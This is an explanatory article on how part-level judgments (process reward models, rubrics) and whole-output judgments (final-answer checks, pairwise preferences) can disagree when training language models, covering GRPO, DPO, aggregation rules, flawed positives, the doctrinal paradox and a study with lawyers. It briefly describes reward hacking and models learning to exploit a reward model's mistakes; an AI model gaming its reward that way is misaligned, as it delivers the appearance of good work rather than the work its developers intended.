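# When part-level and whole-output judgments disagree about which response is better

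## What are part-level and whole-output judgments?

A language model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training a model on a large body of existing text, developers usually train it further on judgments of what it writes. These judgments come from people, other models or automatic checkers, and the training makes responses that were judged favorably more likely. Developers of image and video models do much the same.

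A whole-output judgment is a single score, verdict or preference for the complete response or its final result. For example, a judge might decide that the answer matches the key, or that the left-hand essay is better than the right-hand one. A part-level judgment is a score or preference for one piece of the response or for one criterion. A judge might decide that step 4 is valid, or that the essay is clear. Researchers on mathematical reasoning call feedback on each step "process supervision" and feedback on the final result "outcome supervision". OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines the terms this way.

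The two judgments sometimes favour different responses, and whoever trains the model then has to decide which response to reward. Knowing how a judgment affects a model in training helps explain why that decision is hard.

### How a model learns from judgments

Many judgments come as preference pairs, in which a judge has labelled one of two responses to the same prompt "chosen" and the other "rejected". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual way to learn from these pairs in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They assume that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response is 0.5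 when the scores are equal and rises as the gap between them widens.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. If the language model moves too far away, it can start reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

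Some tasks need no reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A reward based only on the final result, like this one, is called an outcome reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that works with either source of reward. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among its later uses. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses, and a response's reward counts only relative to the rest of its group:

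$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the weight that training gives to token $t$ of response $i$. Training makes the token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

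The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose two of four responses have the right answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each token in the right responses gets an advantage of +1, even if it is part of a silly remark, and each token in the wrong ones gets −1. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

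GRPO also has a version for step scores. A process reward model (PRM), which is a model that scores each step of a solution, supplies one reward per step. The algorithm normalizes all the step rewards in the group as before, and then adds up, for each token, the rewards of the steps that end at or after it:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j\,:\,e_j \ge t} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

Here $\tilde{r}_{i,j}$ is the normalized reward of step $j$ in response $i$, and $e_j$ is the position of that step's last token. Training can now reinforce or discourage tokens in the same response by different amounts, though each token still gets credit or blame for everything that comes after it.

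Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on preference pairs directly. It first turns the model's own probabilities into a score for each response:

$$s(y) = \beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Training then minimizes a loss on the two scores in each pair:

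$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\right)\right]$$

In these formulas, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, normally a copy from before this training. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method ties the model to the reference, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

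The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one label on a pair affects every token in both responses. Training on that label lowers the probability of the good sentences in the rejected response along with the bad ones.

### Places and aspects

A part can be a piece of the output, such as a reasoning step, a token, a region of an image, a segment of a video, or a factual claim in a text. *DenseDPO* (2025) is a method for video models that replaces the single label on a pair of videos with a preference for each short segment. *BioPRM* (2026) uses a judgment on every step of a biology laboratory protocol and a separate judgment on the whole protocol.

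A part can also be an aspect, a criterion that applies throughout the response, such as accuracy or clarity. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, GPT-4 scored about 256,000 responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). A rubric extends this approach to a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge checks one by one.

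A low score on step 4 shows where the problem is, so a training method can target the tokens in that step, whereas a low score for clarity doesn't identify a particular part to target. The distinction is not always sharp. For example, a rubric for medical answers might include whether the response names a certain drug interaction, which a single sentence can settle.

### Two kinds of conflict

A reversal is a pair of responses in which the part-level judgments favour one response and the whole-output judgment favours the other. Reversals can occur even when there is no right answer. For example, a judge may score one essay higher for accuracy and clarity while readers prefer the other. Part-level judgments can also conflict with each other. According to *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), a dataset that pools preferences on several criteria inevitably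 contains such conflicts, and DPO on the full dataset works worse as the number of conflicts increases.

A mismatch is a conflict inside a single response, whose steps earn one verdict and whose result earns the opposite one. For tasks with a checkable answer there are four possibilities:

| | Right result (outcome reward 1) | Wrong result (outcome reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound steps** | The judgments agree: good | Mismatch: good work goes unrewarded |
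| **Flawed steps** | Mismatch: a flawed positive | The judgments agree: bad |

A flawed positive is a response that reaches the correct final answer but contains an invalid step. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from its training data. In the puzzle, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The solver must find it in as few weighings as possible on a balance. The response starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The balance would tip even if all the coins were genuine, because 3 grams would be weighed against 8, so the deductions that follow have no basis. The response still gives the correct answer of two weighings.

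If every step of a solution is valid, including the last one, which states the answer, then the answer is right. But a solution with sound or mostly sound steps can still be marked wrong, for example because the checker misgrades it or because one step contains a slip. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a solution of the second kind, which has to add up the distinct prime divisors of 1092. The first ten steps are sound, but the eleventh divides 91 by 3 and gets 31, and the solution ends on 36 instead of 25.

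Whether such a solution counts as sound depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that combines part scores into one score. Suppose a PRM gives ten good steps 0.95 each and the bad step 0.05. The mean is high, at 0.87, but the minimum is 0.05 and the product is 0.03. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. They also tried the minimum and found little difference, though the product is slightly biased against longer solutions. Ye and colleagues used the mean.

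Two mismatched responses to the same prompt can produce a reversal. Suppose a second response to the coin puzzle weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram coin, and then the 2- and 3-gram coins against the 5-gram coin. This procedure finds the counterfeit in every case, but the response miscounts and reports three weighings. Anyone judging the steps would prefer it to the baseless response. However, its outcome reward is 0 and the baseless response's is 1, so GRPO would make every token of the baseless response's bad weighing more likely.

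### Step feedback and outcome feedback on mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version of the model to imitate the full human-written solutions in the dataset. The other version had only five worked examples in its prompt and generated its own solutions, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer. They scored both versions by majority vote over 96 attempts at each problem.

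Imitation and outcome feedback had similar error rates on final answers, at 22.3% and 23.5%. The researchers also had people look for incorrect steps in solutions with a right final answer, so their "trace error" is a rate of flawed positives. It was 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for outcome feedback. These figures are noisy because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the rates are 4.8% and 7.9%, and if one rater is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. Outcome feedback has the higher rate under either rule, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

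Outcome feedback needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem, while imitation needed hundreds. A reward model can also learn more about steps from outcome labels than one might expect. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on final-answer labels alone and another, a PRM, on human marks of the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. When they used these models to choose among the imitation model's attempts, trace error fell to 4.4% with the first and 3.5% with the PRM. The first model's judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They guess that recognizing a valid step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

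Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with models built on GPT-4, far more human labels and a harder problem set, MATH. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the project, stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions only to set them out step by step, and did not improve it with reinforcement learning. They used each reward model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, then checked its final answer. The PRM's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for majority vote.

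That test measures how well step scores identify right answers, and it does not count flawed positives. The training sets also differed. The outcome model's set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that earlier PRMs had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model was trained on the same solutions and the large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans. Step labels again gave better results at every dataset size. Outcome labels that required every step to pass worked better than those that only checked the final answer, which the researchers attributed to flawed positives. Lightman and colleagues attributed the near tie that Uesato and colleagues had found to scale, because the two methods perform about equally when there are few step labels.

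Step labels from people remain expensive and hard to scale, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. Reinforcement learning on checkable final answers needs neither step labels nor a PRM, and it has since become what Ye and colleagues call a predominant approach to mathematical reasoning.

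## Why can better parts make a worse response?

Part-level and whole-output judgments can come apart for several reasons:

- One fatal error outweighs many good parts.
- Something is missing, so no part shows the fault.
- Parts that are fine alone contradict or repeat each other.
- The response makes an early error and later repairs it.
- The judge of the parts, or the judge of the whole, is wrong.

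A further cause arises only when several judges vote, and it has its own literature in law and philosophy.

### One fatal error

Suppose a PRM scores two five-step solutions to the same problem. Response A gets 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and its answer is wrong. Response B gets 0.7, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and its answer is right. A has the higher score on four of the five steps, but which response comes out ahead overall depends on the aggregation rule:

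| Aggregation rule | A (wrong answer) | B (right answer) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Product | 0.131 | 0.141 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.666 | 0.676 | B |
| Last step | 0.2 | 0.9 | B |

The geometric mean of $n$ scores is the $n$-th root of their product, so here it is the fifth root.

The pair is a reversal under the mean but not under the other rules. Four good steps can make up for a bad one in a mean, but in a calculation a wrong last step ruins the answer however good the first four were. Summed rubric scores have the same weakness, since meeting easy criteria can offset a fatal omission.

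The minimum suits calculations better, but it ignores everything except the worst step. A solution whose lowest step score is 0.4 gets the same score whether it has one such step or five. The product depends on every step, but small changes would reverse its ranking of this pair. If A's last step scored 0.22 instead of 0.2, A's product would be 0.144 and A would win. B would also lose if it had a sixth step with a score of 0.9, because its product would fall to 0.127, even though no step in either solution scores higher than 0.9. The geometric mean corrects for length, so the extra step would raise B's to 0.709.

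The right rule also depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) distinguishes the chance that a step is correct from the chance that the solution will reach the right answer from that point. The product or the minimum makes sense for scores of the first kind. The last score is the better choice for the second kind because it already reflects the whole solution, while multiplying would count the same risk several times. If B's scores are of the second kind, they describe a solution that looked doubtful at step 2 and then recovered.

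Researchers combine step scores in different ways. The experiments in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) use the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for PRMs with other kinds of score. *Grounding the Score* (2026), on reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean because one badly mistaken premise can invalidate a whole solution. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares four rules for picking the best of several solutions. The maximum did badly. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers adopted the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), scoring solutions by the last step or by the product gave average accuracies within about one percentage point of each other for each of three language models.

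The choice between reasonable rules often has little effect on how many answers are right, but it has more effect on which solution ranks first. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) used a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team to pick one of 32 solutions to each problem, once with the product and once with the geometric mean. On 500 GSM8K problems, each rule picked a right answer 447 times, but they picked different solutions to 121 of the problems. On 500 MATH problems, the product was right 372 times and the geometric mean 369 times, but they picked different solutions to 216. A training method that rewarded the top solution would reinforce different reasoning in those cases depending on the rule, even though the number of right answers would barely change.

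### Something is missing

A judge who scores a response part by part cannot score what the response leaves out. Suppose someone who is taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache. A response might give the correct dose, interval and daily maximum but not mention that the cold remedy counts towards that maximum. A judge who checks the sentences one at a time will find nothing wrong, because each is true, but the response is dangerous because the person could exceed the maximum without knowing it.

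Omitting a step can even raise the score. Deleting a step with score $s$ divides the product of the step scores by $s$, so the product rises whenever $s$ is below 1, including when the argument needs that step. In Zheng's example, a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the 0.7 step raises the product from 0.454 to 0.648. It also raises the geometric mean from 0.821 to 0.865, as deleting any step that scores below the geometric mean of the whole does. The minimum rises only if the deleted step scored lower than every other step.

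This arithmetic assumes that the other scores stay the same, but a PRM might give lower scores to the steps after the deleted one. To test this, Zheng took a solution from each pool of 32, deleted one step, had the scoring model score the shortened copy, and put that copy into the pool in place of another solution. This changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all seven scoring models, on both GSM8K and MATH. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points and ranged from 0.7 points for the Qwen PRM on GSM8K to 26.7 for a small model that was not built to score steps.

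A changed selection doesn't prove that the reasoning got worse, and the models were somewhat sensitive to gaps in the argument. Deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one, by 9 to 41 percentage points depending on the model and problem set.

### Parts that clash

Some faults appear only when the parts are read together. A travel plan might schedule a museum visit in Rome at ten on Tuesday and, in another section, a train out of Rome at nine that morning. Each entry is sensible alone, but the traveller can't do both. The plan might also recommend the same excellent restaurant every evening. Each recommendation is good, but the traveller would probably prefer a plan with more variety.

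The order of the parts also matters. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie out of true statements in a misleading order. A language model split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, a program shuffled the events, and the model then wrote them up as a smooth story in the new order. In one example, a man called Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy then goes out with John. In the misleading version, Amy goes out with John first, so this seems to have provoked the violence.

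The researchers then measured how well automatic judges could tell accurate summaries from misleading ones. They used AUC-ROC, the probability that a judge scores a random accurate summary above a random misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each one against the source, got 50.45% using GPT-4o mini as the checker. The same model got 64.23% when it read the whole summary and gave a single score.

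Reading the whole text worked better here, but still not well. GPT-4o mini got 68.77% when the shuffling was heavy and only 58.57% when it was light. It is a small model from 2024, and a current one may well do better. A stronger model wouldn't fix the part-by-part method, though, because each fact in a misleading summary is true. But when Zheng and colleagues added a check on the order of events to the check on facts, the combination beat the existing part-by-part methods by more than 8%.

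### An early error, later repaired

Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it. Suppose B's second step contained such a mistake and scored 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the third step corrected it. B's mean would be 0.64, its minimum 0.1 and its product 0.035. A would score higher on all three despite its wrong answer, and only the last-step rule would still put B first. The minimum and the product worked well when the error was fatal, but they do badly here because they penalize a corrected error as heavily as a fatal one.

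PRMs have had trouble with these solutions for another reason too. Many of them learned from data in which the labelling stopped at the first error, on the assumption that everything after it was wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with right answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solution made an error and corrected it. The PRMs had to decide whether each solution was correct:

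| PRM | No errors | Error, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues proposed labelling a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. They had a reasoning model label solutions this way, then trained a process reward model (PRM) on the labels. When this PRM chose among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other PRMs.

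A solution in which a mistake is later corrected may not deserve full marks. The mistake doesn't matter to someone who wants only the answer, but a student learning the method might prefer a solution without it.

### One of the judges is wrong

A reversal can also be a measurement error. Many PRMs learn from step labels produced by Monte Carlo estimation rather than by people. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. In one version that Zhang and colleagues used, a step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer. The label therefore depends on the model that writes the continuations as well as on the step. A strong model may recover from a bad step, which then counts as correct, and a weak model may fail to reach the right answer from a good step, which then counts as incorrect.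 Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way, and the labels matched on only 79% of the steps. They matched less often in longer solutions.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) offers a partial remedy. A language model checks whether each successful continuation reached the answer by revising the step in question. If it did, the continuation no longer counts in that step's favour. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a language model to judge the steps directly, and kept only the solutions where its judgments matched the Monte Carlo labels on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data.

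They also found that PRMs that are better at judging steps are not always better at picking right answers. They trained PRMs on three kinds of label and tested them on two tasks. The first was to find the first error in a solution. This was scored by F1, out of 100, which is high only if the PRM does well on both flawed and sound solutions. The second task was to pick the best of eight solutions.

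| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order of the three PRMs in the last column is the reverse of their order in the column before it. The first test separates them clearly, but the differences in right answers on the second are small, so the safest reading is that the second test hardly distinguishes them.

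Judges of whole outputs also make mistakes. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and GPT-4o mini accepted many of the misleading summaries in MontageLie. It helps to check both judgments for mistakes before deciding whether to trust the parts or the whole.

### When several judges vote

A group of judges can produce a conflict even if each judge is careful. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) retells the standard example, which comes from the legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

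| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the doctrinal paradox, or discursive dilemma. It can easily happen when people label the steps of a solution. If one of three labellers objects only to step 3, another only to step 7, and the third finds no errors, a majority approves every step even though two of the three think the solution is flawed.

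List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered any rule that turns the judgments of two or more people on connected statements into a set of group judgments. The group's judgments must be complete, so that it accepts each statement or its negation. They must also be consistent and include whatever follows from them. No rule can guarantee this and also meet three conditions:

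- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** everyone's judgments have equal weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a statement depends only on what individuals think of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The court case shows this for three judges. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept the first premise, P, two accept the second premise, Q, and two accept "P and Q are not both true". The group must therefore accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it has to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q are both true", which is also a contradiction.

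Later theorems reached similar conclusions from weaker conditions. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes one that covers the court case. Suppose a group judges each statement separately, possibly by a different rule for each, and always accepts what its members unanimously accept. Its judgments can be complete and consistent every time only if one person decides everything.

In practice, groups give up one of the requirements. In the premise-based procedure, they vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, so the verdict on liability no longer depends only on what the judges think about liability. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the conclusion and take no position on the premises. The defendant in the example is liable only under the premise-based procedure.

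### Which procedure finds the truth?

If the question has a right answer, the two procedures can be compared by how often they find it. Take three judges who are each right 70% of the time on each premise, and whose errors are all independent. The probability that a majority is right about one premise is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure gives the right verdict when the majority is right about both, which has a probability of $0.784^2 = 0.615$. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge votes for the conclusion only if they accept both premises, with a probability of $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The probability that at least two of the three do so is

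$$0.49^3 + 3 \times 0.49^2 \times 0.51 = 0.485$$

If both premises are false, the premise-based procedure goes wrong only when the majority is wrong about both, so it is right with a probability of $1 - 0.216^2 = 0.953$. Each judge now wrongly accepts both premises with a probability of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The probability that at least two do so is 0.023, so the conclusion-based procedure is right with a probability of 0.977. The same method covers the case of one true and one false premise:

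| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One true, one false | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Both premises false | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Whenever a majority accepts both premises, each premise also has a majority. The premise-based procedure therefore accepts the conclusion every time the conclusion-based one does, and sometimes when the conclusion-based one rejects it. This helps if the conclusion is true and hurts if it is false, so the better procedure depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, the premise-based procedure reaches the correct conclusion 80.7% of the time and the conclusion-based one 80.9%. If each is true 80% of the time, the figures are 69.7% and 63.3%.

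These figures agree with the general results of Bovens and Rabinowicz. *Democracy and Argument* finds that the premise-based procedure is usually more reliable, but that the conclusion-based one can do better when there are few voters, they are not very competent, and the premises are seldom true. It also finds that the premise-based procedure always reaches the right verdict for the right reasons more often. In the example, it does so 61.5% of the time in every row of the table, compared with 48.5% for the conclusion-based procedure. When both premises are false, the conclusion-based procedure is right 97.7% of the time, but in about half of those cases no majority of voters judged both premises correctly.

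Adding judges doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2001) shows that, with two premises, the conclusion-based procedure requires judges who are right more than $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 70.7%, of the time on each premise. Below that level, a judge is more likely than not to reject a true conclusion, and the chance that the majority gets it right falls towards zero as the group grows. The premise-based procedure requires only judges who are right more than half the time. With $k$ premises, the threshold for the conclusion-based procedure is $0.5^{1/k}$, which is 93.3% for ten premises. By this reasoning, a large panel voting on whether a ten-step solution is entirely sound would reject most sound solutions unless its members were right more than 93.3% of the time on each step.

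All of this assumes that the panel members' errors are independent. If the panel consists of several copies of one language model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and their majority vote may be little better than a single copy's judgment.

A more basic limit of the analogy with model training is that the paradox needs several judges. Mongin notes that the two procedures coincide when there is only one. A single consistent judge who accepts both premises also accepts the conclusion, and with 70% accuracy on each premise, that judge accepts a true conclusion 49% of the time under either procedure. The paradox can therefore explain a reversal when a panel of labellers or models votes on both the steps and the whole, but not the reversal between responses A and B, where one PRM scored the steps and the result was checked against an answer key.

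## Which judgment is closer to what people want?

When readers prefer one essay but the other has the higher rubric total, there is usually no answer key to show which is better. Each method is also its own definition of quality, so researchers who test rubric totals by how well they match overall preferences have already assumed that the preferences are right. They have the same problem if they test the preferences against the totals.

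Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, showed how much the choice of test can matter when comparing two kinds of whole-output judgment. They trained one reward model on ratings, which score a single response from 1 to 7, and another on rankings, which identify the better of two responses. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model, and people then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people gave rankings, the reward model trained on rankings raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, against 5.3 for the one trained on ratings. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, so the model trained on ratings did slightly better.

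### Finding a third standard

A fair test of the two methods needs a standard that comes from neither. Researchers can have a model deliberately write a better and a worse response, then check which method favours the better one. However, people may not care about the difference between those responses. Answer keys avoid that problem, but they exist only for questions with definite answers.

Later outcomes, such as how well a job applicant does after being hired, are closer to what people ultimately want, but other causes affect them too. A strong legal brief can lose because the facts favour the other side, as Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *JudgmentBench* (2026). Some researchers use the choices people make in everyday work, such as which of two code suggestions a programmer keeps. These choices are realistic, but they are themselves whole-output judgments, so they can't show that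 whole-output judgments are right.

Agreement among judges can't replace a third standard, because judges may share a mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several models score the same responses on the same criteria. In all seven datasets with graded scales, the models agreed more with each other than with the human labels. On a set of learners' essays, agreement averaged 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

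### A test with practising lawyers

JudgmentBench uses constructed quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues took 30 tasks from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company. In one, a lawyer has to draft a memo on what happens to employees' shares in a merger. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. An answer gains points for meeting criteria and loses them for faults such as invented facts.

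Claude Opus 4.6 was the writer, and its instructions called for answers at one of three levels, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Each answer had the same target level for all six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each pair. No lawyer did both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

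| | Whole comparisons | Rubric totals |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the better answer | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which a lawyer's judgment favoured the answer from the higher level. Guessing would give 0.5, and a tie between two rubric totals counts as half. The difference of 0.127 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.067 to 0.186. To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task and compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

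Pooling the lawyers' judgments explains why the second gap is much larger than the first. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. Pooling improves the rubric totals less, because everyone who uses a rubric with the wrong criteria makes the same error. The win rate is therefore the better guide when only one person judges each pair, as often happens when developers collect training data.

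### How much of this is length?

In 99.3% of the pairs, the better answer was also the longer one, so always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again. This time Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that being longer helps the excellent answer by $L$, being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and all other differences help it by $Q$:

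$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad\qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Solving these gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%.

Some of that 66% may not be bias. A longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers in other ways. If length were balanced, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time, not much more than the 54.2% for rubric totals. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the follow-up didn't use rubric scoring, and a rubric that mostly checks completeness probably favours longer answers too.

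The advantage of comparisons was also smallest among the most experienced lawyers. Those with at least 20 years in practice favoured the better answer 55.7% of the time in comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics, while those with four to seven years did so 74.3% and 55.5% of the time. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so this could be chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers care about something other than what the prompt varied, in which case the intended order is not quite what clients would want.

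### Why the rubric totals did badly

In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria, the better and worse answers earned the same number of points. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time, the same 75.4% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. The criteria favored the better answer more often than the worse one, but with so many ties, the difference in total score depends on a few items and on any errors in scoring them.

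One possible reason is that an answer might earn no credit for handling an ambiguity better or taking a clearer position. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those 67 concerned completeness.

Deductions caused a separate problem when GPT-5.4 did the scoring:

| Intended level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
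| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more, and the excellent ones ended up with the lowest total. They were longer, which probably gave GPT-5.4 more places to find fault. When Yang and colleagues ignored the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answer above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the human scorers, the share rose only from 57% to 63%, so deductions don't explain much of the lawyers' result.

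All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the better answer in 89.0% of comparisons but gave it the higher rubric total 46.5% of the time. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%.

Other rubrics might do better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that CalibratedRubric, a method that drops the criteria model judges can't score consistently, brought rubric scores on JudgmentBench closer to human labels. Rewording rubrics until the judges agree is less promising. The paper's main finding is that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

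### Who should weigh the parts?

A rubric total also depends on how much weight someone gives each criterion. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that the person judging should choose those weights. If annotators score a text separately for coherence, factual accuracy and grammar, a plain average assumes that all three matter equally. Because the three affect one another, an average may also count one fault twice, as when bad grammar makes a text incoherent. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that annotators who score separate qualities also say directly which text they prefer.

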